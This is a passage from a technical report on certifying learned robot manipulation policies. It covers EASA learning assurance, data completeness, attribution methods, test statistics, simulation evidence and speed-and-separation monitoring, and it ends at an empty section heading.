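Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA does not prescribe how engineers should produce such a table. Werner's method starts from a description of how people will use the system, breaks the system into functions, and derives the component's ODD from those functions. For the arm, this would show that the camera's position matters for grasping and the clamp's condition matters for loading.

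### Why manipulation is harder to bound

Manipulation has no agreed taxonomy comparable to *ISO 34503*. Kim and colleagues compare manipulation with navigation and legged locomotion on five sources of difficulty, including physical contact, instructions that the robot has to interpret, and unsafe behaviour that can go unnoticed when the task is completed. Manipulation is the only one of the three for which they rate all five as central. Navigation typically involves no physical contact, and locomotion typically involves no instructions to interpret.

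Contact is hard to describe because small differences can change the outcome. A part that is misaligned by half a millimetre may jam in the clamp, and the camera may not show the misalignment. Friction, gripper pad wear and cable stiffness are also mostly invisible. Car developers can look up the speed limit and weather for a street, but robot developers have no published source for the friction of the parts in a tray.

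Object variety is manageable in the loading cell because the factory can list its eight parts. A kitchen robot's ODD might list "mugs", but that covers both a mug with a cracked handle and one full of hot coffee. Household objects have no equivalent of the design standards that limit how much roads vary.

Free-form instructions are even harder to cover. With 50 verbs, 200 objects and 20 places, a user can form 200,000 simple commands, and most will never appear in the training data. A list of permitted words doesn't solve this, because the danger often depends on the scene. "Put the knife in the drawer" is harmless unless someone is reaching into the drawer. EASA acknowledges that some parameters have to be defined by meaning instead of numerical ranges, and that nobody can list every possible image background. For now, the most defensible ODD for a manipulation policy is a short list of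 objects and commands, but this restriction removes much of the flexibility that makes a VLA attractive.

### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA's process for machine-learning components, called *learning assurance*, replaces the part of ordinary software development in which engineers trace requirements to code. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

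| Step | What EASA expects | For the loading arm |
|---|---|---|
| ODD of the component | Parameters, ranges and dependencies, reviewed by experts | The table of conditions above |
| Data requirements | Rules on accuracy, origin, labels, integrity and independence | A known operator, camera calibration and control delay for each recording |
| Completeness and representativeness | Data that cover the ODD and match how often conditions occur | Counts of demonstrations by part, tray position and lighting |
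| Training | A documented model, training settings and results that others can reproduce | Similar behaviour from several training runs with different random starts |
| Verification of the trained model | Performance on unseen data, and behaviour under noise and in adverse conditions | Trials with glare, camera noise and a sleeve in view |
| Verification after implementation | Checks that the version on the target computer behaves like the trained one | The same trials on the robot's own computer and cameras |

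Applying this table to demonstrations raises a problem when engineers divide the data. EASA wants separate sets for training, tuning and the final test, with no data point shared between the test set and the others. Two camera frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are different data points but show almost the same scene. If engineers assign frames at random, the training set will contain near-copies of the test frames. They should instead assign each whole demonstration to a single set, and preferably reserve some operators and recording days entirely for the test.

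Verifying the trained model is a more serious problem. In one of EASA's worked examples, a visual landing aid, engineers can compare the model's output for each recorded image with a correct answer. But a manipulation policy's actions change what its camera sees next, so small errors can compound, as in the earlier cup example. A low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will behave, and engineers have to run it on the robot or in a simulator to find out.

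EASA also asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the component could do in operation than in development. The concept paper gives a classical formula:

gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose d is one million, errors run from 0 to 1, and the developer has ten million camera frames, or about 278 hours at ten frames a second. The formula then allows a gap of up to 0.55, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 390 years of recording. EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but successive frames are not. EASA mentions bounds from a large test set as an alternative, but for a policy each independent test example has to be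 a whole rollout.

The last step, implementation, can change the policy's behaviour too. Developers may round the policy's weights to make it fit on the robot's computer, and the rounded version produces slightly different actions. These differences may look acceptable when tested on individual recorded images but still grow during a rollout. To compare the two versions of a diffusion policy, engineers also need to start both from the same random numbers, because otherwise even two runs of the same version will differ. The hardware adds uncertainty because EASA's existing guidance does not account for some features of the graphics processors that such policies usually run on.

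When an approved component moves to a new site, EASA calls this a change of installation. Engineers revisit the ODD's boundaries, collect data for any conditions that differ and repeat the checks on the trained model. This is considerable work for a company with fifty customer sites, though less than starting again. EASA does not currently accept components that keep learning in operation.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

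The University of York's method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), addresses similar topics in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021. At each stage, developers fill in a GSN argument pattern, so their work goes directly into the safety case.

AMLAS starts with a safety requirement on the whole system and derives from it what the learned component must do. For the sharp part at face height, the component's requirement might be that the policy always holds the part with its long end down. The training data must then include demonstrations of every part in every orientation in the tray, with the operator always choosing the safe grip. Without this link to a hazard, a team could collect thousands of demonstrations that are good for teaching loading but do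 little to teach the policy to handle the sharp edge safely.

AMLAS requires developers to justify the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It also keeps the verification data from the people who train the model, who might otherwise adjust the model until it passes.

*ISO/PAS 8800*, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats the data set as an engineered product with its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. Developers also analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to hazardous output. In the grey glove example, the shortcoming would be that no demonstration shows a gloved hand near the castings, and the hazardous output would be the gripper closing on a gloved hand. The team could then record new demonstrations, or conclude that the branch needs a force limit that works regardless of what the policy has learned.

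### What "complete" means for demonstrations

One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. The eight parts, twelve tray positions, four orientations, three light levels and two surface states (dry and oily) make 2,304 boxes, and 500 demonstrations can fill at most 22 percent of them. EASA's objective for evaluating the trained model requires only coverage of every *pair* of parameters, for which 96 well-chosen trials are enough in this example.

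Both counts leave out most of what happens after the arm starts moving. Two rollouts can begin in the same box, but in one of them the part slips and ends up crooked in the gripper. Completeness for a policy has to include the states that its own mistakes lead to, which nobody knows before training it. Developers can run the policy, record corrections where it goes wrong, add them to the data and train again. But the new policy makes different mistakes, and EASA warns that such iterations can invalidate the test set.

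EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, provides a grid for selecting methods to check data sets. According to the concept paper, extensive expert judgement is still expected in most cases. For the arm, this means involving someone who knows how parts slip and jam, as well as someone who knows statistics.

Recoveries from mistakes are the most obvious gap in the training data. Operators often restart a recording when something goes wrong, and engineers delete untidy recordings before training. Both habits make the data look better but remove examples of what to do after a mistake. EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers as a source of error. A better practice is to keep the whole recording, mark where the mistake happened and train only on the recovery, so that the policy doesn't learn the mistake.

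Near-failures also create a conflict between completeness and representativeness. If a part slips once in 200 cycles, 500 typical demonstrations contain only two or three slips. The team could deliberately cause another hundred, which would give the policy more to learn from but make slips look far more common than they are. A reasonable solution is to add extra near-failures to the training data, keep one test set at natural frequencies, and record another for rare, dangerous situations.

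### Demonstrator error and dataset records

EASA asks for particular care in verifying labels. In image recognition, another person can check a label such as "runway". Checking is harder in imitation learning, where the label is whatever the operator did. Several different actions can be acceptable for the same image, so a checker has no single right answer to compare with.

Even skilled operators can introduce errors into the demonstrations. With a remote-control delay of 0.2 seconds and an arm moving at 0.25 m/s, the operator sees the gripper 5 cm behind its actual position. An operator without force feedback may press parts too hard into the clamp. Operators may also respond to things that the robot's sensors don't record. If an operator pauses because a colleague shouts, the recording shows the arm stopping for no visible reason, and the policy cannot learn when to do the same.

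Good records make problems with the training data much easier to investigate. EASA requires that each data set be traceable to its source and that every processing operation be reproducible. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes a useful format, the datasheet, which records why and how people collected a data set and what it contains. For demonstrations, the datasheet should also give the control device and its delay, the camera calibration, the instructions to operators, and how many recordings were discarded and why. The discarded recordings matter for safety because they probably contain most of the near-failures.

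### Pretraining data that the robot maker never saw

A robot maker that adapts someone else's VLA can document its own demonstrations but usually not the images, text and robot data used to train the original model. Under EASA's guidance, a company that uses an off-the-shelf model unchanged can rely on the supplier's documentation for many of the training objectives, but it has to meet them itself where the documentation falls short, and it needs its own test data. If the company trains the model further, the data objectives apply to the new data, and it has to analyse the original model's functions and deactivate those it does not need.

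Deactivation is difficult for a VLA because the ability to hand over a tool or fold a towel is not contained in a separate module. Replacing free text with eight buttons keeps users from asking for such behaviour but doesn't guarantee that it will never appear. A model pretrained on many handovers might reach for a part in the worker's hand, even though nobody at the factory demonstrated this.

The robot maker can still ensure that its test data were not part of pretraining by recording them in its own cell after the supplier has frozen the model. It can also fix the exact model version and test for specific unwanted behaviour, such as reaching towards hands. It cannot claim that the pretraining data were complete, accurate or free of dangerous demonstrations.

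### Tracing failures to demonstrations

When a policy fails, engineers want to know which demonstrations contributed. Agia's CUPID method addresses this with influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. If g is the gradient of the training loss on that demonstration and H describes the curvature of the total loss, the weights shift in the direction −H⁻¹g.

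CUPID combines this with rollouts of the trained policy. If J is the policy's expected score and ∇J the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, the demonstration's influence on the score is

influence = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ g

The developers run the policy repeatedly, score each rollout and use the results to estimate ∇J. A demonstration ranks high if giving it more weight in training would make the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely. The developers can then remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations, or pick the highest-ranked ones from a new batch, and retrain the policy.

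In *CUPID* (2025), Agia and colleagues reached state-of-the-art results on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, with less than 33 percent of the demonstrations. Tests on a real arm covered data of mixed quality, the choice of strategies that still work when conditions change, and demonstrations with misleading correlations. In the loading cell, for example, operators might always have used the low grip when the blue tray was in place, so that the policy selects its grip by the tray's colour.

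Chen, Lessing and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025). They train a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, then use it to filter the demonstrations. Success rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points compared with training on all the demonstrations. The classifier finds demonstrations that resemble failed rollouts, but it doesn't estimate whether training on them caused any failures.

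Both methods optimise task success, and this could make a robot less safe. Suppose one operator always waits until the worker's hands are clear of the tray, and the policy's slower rollouts run out of time. Curation would then tend to remove the most careful demonstrations. Removing two thirds of the data could also leave many of the boxes in the completeness count empty.

CUPID's formula accepts other scores, so engineers could instead apply a penalty whenever a sharp edge rises above the height limit. This requires rollouts in which the edge exceeds the limit. If that happens once in 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 100 has a 90 percent chance of containing no such rollouts. Scoring the highest point the edge reaches in each rollout would give more information, because near-misses would then count too.

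| Learning-assurance objective | What attribution and curation could contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data and labels | A short list of suspect demonstrations for a person to review | A definition of a correct action |
| Finding systematic errors | Groups of demonstrations behind a repeated failure | Enough examples of rare hazards |
| Stability of training | An estimate of how the policy changes when some data change | Proof that the estimate holds for large networks |
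| Completeness | Hints about which kinds of demonstration help most | A way to find situations that nobody recorded |
| Representativeness | Very little, since curation changes the frequencies on purpose | A way to sample the states that the policy itself will reach |
| Generalisation bounds | Nothing direct | A bound tight enough to use for a policy that affects its own inputs |
| Assurance of pretraining data | Nothing without access to the data | Access, or an accepted substitute for it |

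Influence functions rely on approximations that can fail for large neural networks, so engineers should check any diagnosis by retraining without the suspect demonstrations and repeating the rollouts. Even a correct ranking covers only the demonstrations that exist. If the arm hits a kneeling worker and no demonstration includes one, the method will still rank some demonstration as the most harmful, but deleting it won't teach the policy to avoid kneeling workers.

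## What testing before release can show

Running the robot is the most direct way to find out what its policy does, including in states that no demonstration reached. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent. The chance that n rollouts in a row all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance drops below 5 percent, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The value of p at which it equals 5 percent is the *95 percent upper bound* on the failure rate:

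p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Rollouts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a policy succeeds in all fifty test rollouts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 5.8 percent, or about one failure in 17 rollouts. A single failure among the fifty raises the bound to 9.1 percent.

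Harm is naturally measured per hour of operation. If nobody is harmed in T hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/T per hour. To show that an arm hurts someone less than once in a million hours, its maker needs about three million hours without harm, which would take fifty arms almost seven years of running day and night. If one injury occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours. The target is not very strict, since it allows one injury a year in a company where 500 people each spend 2,000 hours a year beside an arm.

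Agility's humanoids have logged 65,000 hours. If nobody was hurt and neither the policy nor the setting changed in that time, those hours could show at best that the injury rate is below 4.6 per 100,000 hours. They can't show this for Digit 5, because it works without a barrier, which is a different setting.

### Ways to misread a clean record

The formula assumes independent rollouts. In *HolidayFactory*, a simulated benchmark of industrial robot tasks, the robot does a series of jobs without the scene being reset, so a part left crooked by one job can spoil the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit, or allowing for the dependence between its jobs. In the worst case, fifty successful jobs from five runs count as only five independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 45 percent.

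Testing several versions of a policy makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a company tests ten versions in turn and releases the first to complete fifty rollouts without failure. If every version fails 6 percent of rollouts, each has a 4.5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 37 percent. An assessor should therefore ask about the failed tests as well as the one in the safety case.

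During testing before release, usually nobody is close enough to the robot to be hurt, so testers have to estimate the injury rate from other events, such as the gripper entering the space where a worker's head could be. If this happens once in 200 hours, a head is there 1 percent of the time, and one such encounter in ten causes an injury, the estimate is one injury in 200,000 hours. Each factor needs its own evidence. Multiplying them also assumes that the worker is no more likely to lean in when the arm misbehaves, which is false if workers reach in to free jammed parts.

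### How cars and aircraft deal with the same limit

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than existing traffic. Traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

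Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability required of flight-critical software. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which would also take an infeasible amount of testing to confirm.

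Aircraft makers nevertheless work to the one-in-a-billion target, relying on the aircraft's architecture as well as on testing and the development process. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers can make a good case that two pumps on different engines fail independently. But if a robot ran two copies of a manipulation policy, glare would cause the same mistake in both, and even separately trained policies may not fail independently, because they may share demonstrations or a pretrained model.

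An arm maker can reduce the testing needed by adding a stop that works separately from the policy. Suppose the policy sends the arm towards a worker at most once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails in at most one of 10,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the arm strikes someone at most once in ten million hours. Supporting the first figure takes 3,000 hours without the policy sending the arm towards a worker, which five arms can complete in 25 days. Supporting the second takes 30,000 successful stops, or component data and analysis instead, but engineers need not repeat that work each time they retrain the policy. This approach does not help with hazards that have no separate safeguard, such as a sharp part that is safe only if the policy grips it the right way round.

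### How researchers test policies now

Tests in robot learning are far smaller than this. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of these, 89 report a real-robot experiment, but 19 of those don't state the number of trials. Among the papers that give a number per task or condition, the most common is ten. If a policy succeeds in five out of ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 24 to 76 percent. Narrowing this to about ten points either way takes around 100 trials.

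Most of these experiments are also designed to show which of two policies is better, whereas a safety assessor needs to know how often one particular policy will cause harm. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) designed hard tasks, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. The team warns that the absolute rates depend heavily on how difficult the testers make the task.

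The Toyota study is a good model of how to run a fair test. In 1,800 real-world trials, it compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on a single task. Each policy had 50 rollouts per task and condition. Evaluators laid out the objects by matching the live camera view to a stored image, then ran every policy from that arrangement in random order. They did not know which policy was running. Someone who hopes the new policy will win might otherwise place a cup slightly better for it, or wait longer before declaring a failure. Overall, pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the task gave better results than training on the task alone.

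A separate group rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 percent of them. Disagreement at that rate hardly affects a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but it would obscure a harm rate of one in a thousand. Tests for harm therefore need instruments, such as a force sensor in a dummy hand, as well as a person with a checklist.

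#### Stopping a comparison early

Fifty rollouts per policy take up a lot of robot time, so researchers would like to stop once the winner is clear. They can't do this with an ordinary statistical test, because checking after every rollout makes them more likely to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. *Sequential tests* account for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP for tasks scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced another that also accepts graded scores, such as the share of subtasks completed.

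Their test keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one with the old policy and one with the new, the tester multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ sets how much weight one pair carries. All three lie between 0 and 1. The tester declares the new policy better once X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight of these in a row are enough. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

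Snyder and colleagues applied their own test, which uses graded scores, to five of the Toyota hardware tasks, which had a budget of 500 rollouts. Their test would have needed 286 rollouts, compared with 376 for STEP. Both methods still assume that rollouts are independent and that conditions do not change.

Graded scores could help with safety too. A tester who records only injuries will probably have nothing to analyse after 50 rollouts, but every rollout gives a useful measurement of peak contact force or closest distance to a dummy. The tester could then tell fairly quickly whether a new policy keeps further away from people than the old one. Estimating how often it will hit someone would still take far more data, or a justified way to extrapolate from near-misses.

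#### Tests in many places

A policy can do well in the laboratory where it was trained and fail elsewhere. To address this, *RoboArena* (2025) made more than 600 blind comparisons between seven policies, with evaluators choosing their own tasks and surroundings. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, none of them trained on the tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13 percent of its attempts in any category of task.

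A second part of *RoboColosseum* is closer to how a company would prepare a robot for a job. Each VLA learned a task from 100 demonstrations recorded at the test site, then had 25 trials. One model, π0.5, completed 93.6 percent of its trials on a two-armed robot, but none of the models completed any task on a humanoid.

The manipulation model LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials on a single research arm, which puts an upper limit of 11 percent on its failure rate there. Evaluators stopped the same model for safety reasons after one trial of the two-armed robot's drawer task. A developer who moves a proven model to a different arm should therefore expect to start testing again.

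The scoring also leaves out information that a safety assessor would need. Evaluators could stop a rollout that risked damaging the robot or nearby objects, and the benchmark counts it as a failure with no progress. Nguyen and colleagues flag the two evaluations they halted altogether, but the success rate does not distinguish a rollout stopped because of danger from one in which the arm never moved. A report written for a safety case should count rollouts stopped because of danger separately and give the reason for each.

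Recorded demonstrations can reduce the robot time needed for testing, but they cannot replace it. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) tested how well a policy's error on recorded data predicts its rank in real rollouts. Ordinary squared error had a rank correlation of −0.61 with performance, where −1 would be perfect. A version that focuses on the critical parts of a task reached −0.87 and identified the best policy. A developer could use such a score to choose which of ten candidate policies to run on the robot, but the score contains no information about people or contact forces.

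### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing uses many rollouts on cases that the robot handles easily. Developers can learn more from the same number of rollouts by searching for the conditions in which the robot starts to fail. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes such a search for picking and placing objects in simulation.

In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulated attempts on each of two arms, one with a two-fingered gripper and one with a suction gripper. For the two-fingered arm, Kim varied eight properties, including the object's friction, mass, size and shape, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joint positions. The sampling method draws from every thin slice of each continuous property's range, leaving no large gaps in any single range. The two-fingered arm succeeded in 33.3 percent of attempts and the suction arm in 74.3 percent.

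For the second stage, Kim found the ranges in which the two-fingered arm had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time and ran another 10,000 attempts there. A curve fitted to the results gives the friction μ at which an object with a mass of m kilograms has an even chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For half of all attempts to succeed, a 0.1 kg object needs a friction of 0.43 and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't follow from the formula. Engineers could turn such a curve directly into a limit on the operating conditions, but a safety limit would need a curve drawn for a much lower failure rate.

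The benefit of the targeted second stage is less clear. Kim also fitted a model that predicts the risk of failure from the object's properties. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the model rates the failed one as riskier 78 percent of the time, up from 75.4 percent with the first stage alone. Kim attributes the improvement to the targeting, but the model fitted to both stages also had twice as much data. The paper reports the same 75.4 percent for evenly spread sampling with 10,000 attempts and with 20,000, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

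The search tested a scripted controller rather than a learned policy. A learned policy could also fail because of lighting, camera angle or background, and small changes in an image might affect it in ways that a smooth curve cannot capture.

For safety, the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. Across both stages, 38 percent of the two-fingered arm's failures were timeouts, 27 percent were lost grips and 20 percent were collisions. At high friction, where the arm succeeded most often, collisions were the most common failure. Engineers who chose operating conditions by success rate alone could see fewer failures overall but a larger share of dangerous ones.

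#### From a search to a failure rate

A search that concentrates on difficult cases exaggerates how often the robot will fail in use. To correct for this, engineers have to weight each group of conditions by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of real work that falls into a group and p is the failure rate measured in that group. Suppose heavy, oily parts make up 0.5 percent of deliveries and the arm drops 40 percent of them, while it drops 1 percent of all others. The overall rate is 0.005 × 0.4 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.2 percent. If the factory changes supplier and the share of heavy, oily parts rises to 5 percent, the overall rate goes up to about 3 percent, even though the policy is the same.

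A search also covers only the properties its designers thought of. Checking Kim's eight properties would not reveal what the arm does when a worker kneels beside the tray. The method is therefore better at finding hazards than at showing that none remain.

#### A pass mark for learned policies

*ROBOGATE* also includes a fixed test of 68 simulated scenarios. Twenty are ordinary, 15 are edge cases such as transparent objects, 10 use deliberately hostile conditions such as very low light, and 23 randomly vary the lighting, colours, positions or camera. To pass, a policy has to grasp successfully at least 92 percent of the time, drop at most 3 percent of objects and never collide. Its speed and missed grasps must also stay close to those of a reference controller.

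If a policy completes 68 test scenarios without a collision, its collision rate could still be as high as 4.3 percent. Even this bound holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of real use, which a hand-picked list isn't. The survey of manipulation safety by Kim and colleagues separates statistical evidence from empirical evidence, and a test on hand-picked scenarios provides empirical evidence.

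All seven vision-language-action models that Kim tested failed every scenario, while the scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One of the seven was a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65 percent on LIBERO-Spatial, a benchmark that runs in a different simulator. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator. But the objects, tables and camera positions also changed, and the model had not trained on the new scenes, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. It does show that developers cannot assume a high benchmark score will carry over to a new robot cell. The model had no collisions in any scenario, but it also never grasped an object.

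### When simulation counts as evidence

A computing cluster that simulates 10,000 arms in real time can complete three million test hours in less than two weeks. This would solve the shortage of test hours if the simulated arms caused harm whenever real ones would.

A policy can perform better or worse in simulation than on a real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. In the Toyota study, two tasks went better on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the difference was probably due to the simulation's time limit, which cut off rollouts that might still have succeeded. The team could not explain the difference for the other task.

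Contact is particularly hard to simulate. Many simulators let solid objects overlap slightly, and a finger that has sunk into an object can hold it in place when it should fall. The choice of friction also affects whether a grasp holds. Abuelsamen describes simulated two-handed grasps that succeeded 54 percent of the time in one simulator and about half as often in another, where the friction was lower. If the simulated jaws hold a part that the real ones would drop, running the simulation for longer won't correct the error.

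Validation has to check how well the simulator predicts the quantity in the safety claim. For the dropped-part hazard, that means how often parts fall and where they land. A matching success rate is not enough, because the simulated parts might jam in the clamp as often as the real ones slip from the gripper. The team should run the simulated and real trials from the same starting positions, record the predictions before the real trials, and include conditions that it didn't use to adjust the simulator. Until Kim runs the 500 real attempts planned to check the failure boundary, the formula describes only the simulated arm.

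#### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator with a known error can still be useful. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) sets out to obtain a valid confidence interval for real performance from a small number of real trials and a large number of simulated ones. The usual approach is to run some trials in both settings, measure the average difference and use it to correct the large simulated sample:

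estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 60 real trials and in 90 percent of the matching simulated trials. If it then succeeds in 88 percent of 5,000 further simulated trials, subtracting the 10-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 78 percent. According to Abuelsamen, combining the two sources reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes are closely related, but not at all when they are unrelated.

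The correction is itself uncertain when harm is rare. If neither the real arm nor the simulated one injures a dummy in 60 paired trials, the measured difference is zero. But by the same formula as before, the real arm could still cause injuries that the simulator misses in up to 4.9 percent of trials. Running millions more simulated trials would not change this figure. To rely on simulation for rare events, engineers need both matching results and a physical reason to trust the simulator, such as measured friction and stopping distances.

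#### How Waymo checks its predictions

Waymo starts many of its simulations from real events. To predict collision rates, it combines observed collisions and near-collisions with *counterfactual* simulations of how a recorded event could have turned out differently. A typical one tests whether a car would have hit a cyclist if the test driver had not taken over. One reference driver in Waymo's collision avoidance tests is a model of an unimpaired driver looking at the conflict.

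Favarò and colleagues treat the resulting figures as estimates that road data must confirm after release, separately for each operational design domain. Minor collisions are more frequent than fatal ones, so a company can check its predictions for them much sooner. Errors in those predictions are a clear warning that the predictions for fatal collisions may also be wrong, though accuracy on minor collisions doesn't prove accuracy on fatal ones.

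A robot maker could replay the moments before each protective stop with the stop removed, to see whether the arm would have reached the worker. This should work reasonably well for an arm moving through free space, where the result depends mostly on positions and speeds. It would work less well for a part slipping out of the gripper, because recordings seldom include friction or the exact points of contact.

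Protective stops are frequent enough that engineers can check the simulator's predicted rate against the real one. If the simulator predicts two stops per 1,000 cycles and the real cell records nine, the simulator's estimate of how often the arm would hurt someone is probably wrong too.

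## Safety functions that do not depend on the learned policy

Engineers usually make a robot safe by assuming that its program could command any motion and limiting how much the robot can harm a person. This practice developed around arms with fixed programs, but it also suits a learned policy because it does not require predicting the policy's next command.

The simplest limits need no electronics. A fence keeps people away, and *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains that mechanical stops on a joint restrict how far the arm can reach even when something breaks. But the worker who refills the loading arm's tray is inside any fence, so the cell also needs safety functions that respond to the worker's position.

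*ISO/TS 15066*, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, recommends four modes. In a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the arm stays powered but does not move while a person is in the shared space. In *hand guiding*, it moves only when a person leads it. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the arm as someone approaches, and *power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the force low.

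A cell can switch between these modes. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) gives rules for doing so in the welding cell from the *YAP* example. If a person enters the safeguarded area while the arm is moving, the welder switches off and the arm changes to speed and separation monitoring. After a stop near the weld spot, the arm restarts only once the person has left and someone has carried out a reset. These rules do not refer to how the arm's program chose its motion, so they could also apply to a learned policy.

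### Keeping the arm and the person apart

Speed and separation monitoring requires the arm to stop before a person can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula from *ISO/TS 15066* for the smallest permitted distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the constant used in the specification, towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop at constant deceleration.

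| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| S_r | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| S_s | The arm's movement while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a hand can reach into the sensing field before detection, plus errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.2 m |
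| S | Total | 1.3 m |

Under the specification, the system can recalculate this distance as speeds change. At 0.5 m/s the same arm stops in half the time and needs only 0.78 m. If the worker stands 0.6 m away, the arm can still move at 0.3 m/s. The loading arm would therefore move slowly for much of the day, unless its designers put the tray further away.

If the policy itself had to detect the person, the required distance would grow to 3.4 m, because the person and the arm would move another 2.1 m closer together during the 0.8-second delay from the earlier action-chunk example. A separate scanner avoids this delay. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a testbed at NIST, the US standards institute, where laser scanners measured the position and speed of anything that moved, and a separate system sent stop and restart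 commands to the robot controller. NIST's later guidance, *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), also assigns this job to observer systems outside the robot.

The calculation is accurate only if its inputs are, and these change as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the example of a robot cell that requires a separation distance of 1.90 m when new. It requires 2.86 m once its braking deceleration has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², its reaction time has increased by 60 milliseconds and its sensor uncertainty has grown by 10 cm. A person standing 2.0 m away would then be 0.86 m too close, despite appearing safe by the original figure.

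Most sensors used to slow a robot arm near people can't tell a person from a vehicle, so a passing delivery cart also slows the arm. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose thermal cameras to distinguish the two, which would let the arm keep working near vehicles. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people and sets the arm's speed accordingly. Both ideas save time, but a mistake in recognising a person directly affects the safety function. The second design is independent of the manipulation policy but still relies on machine learning.

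### Limiting the force of contact

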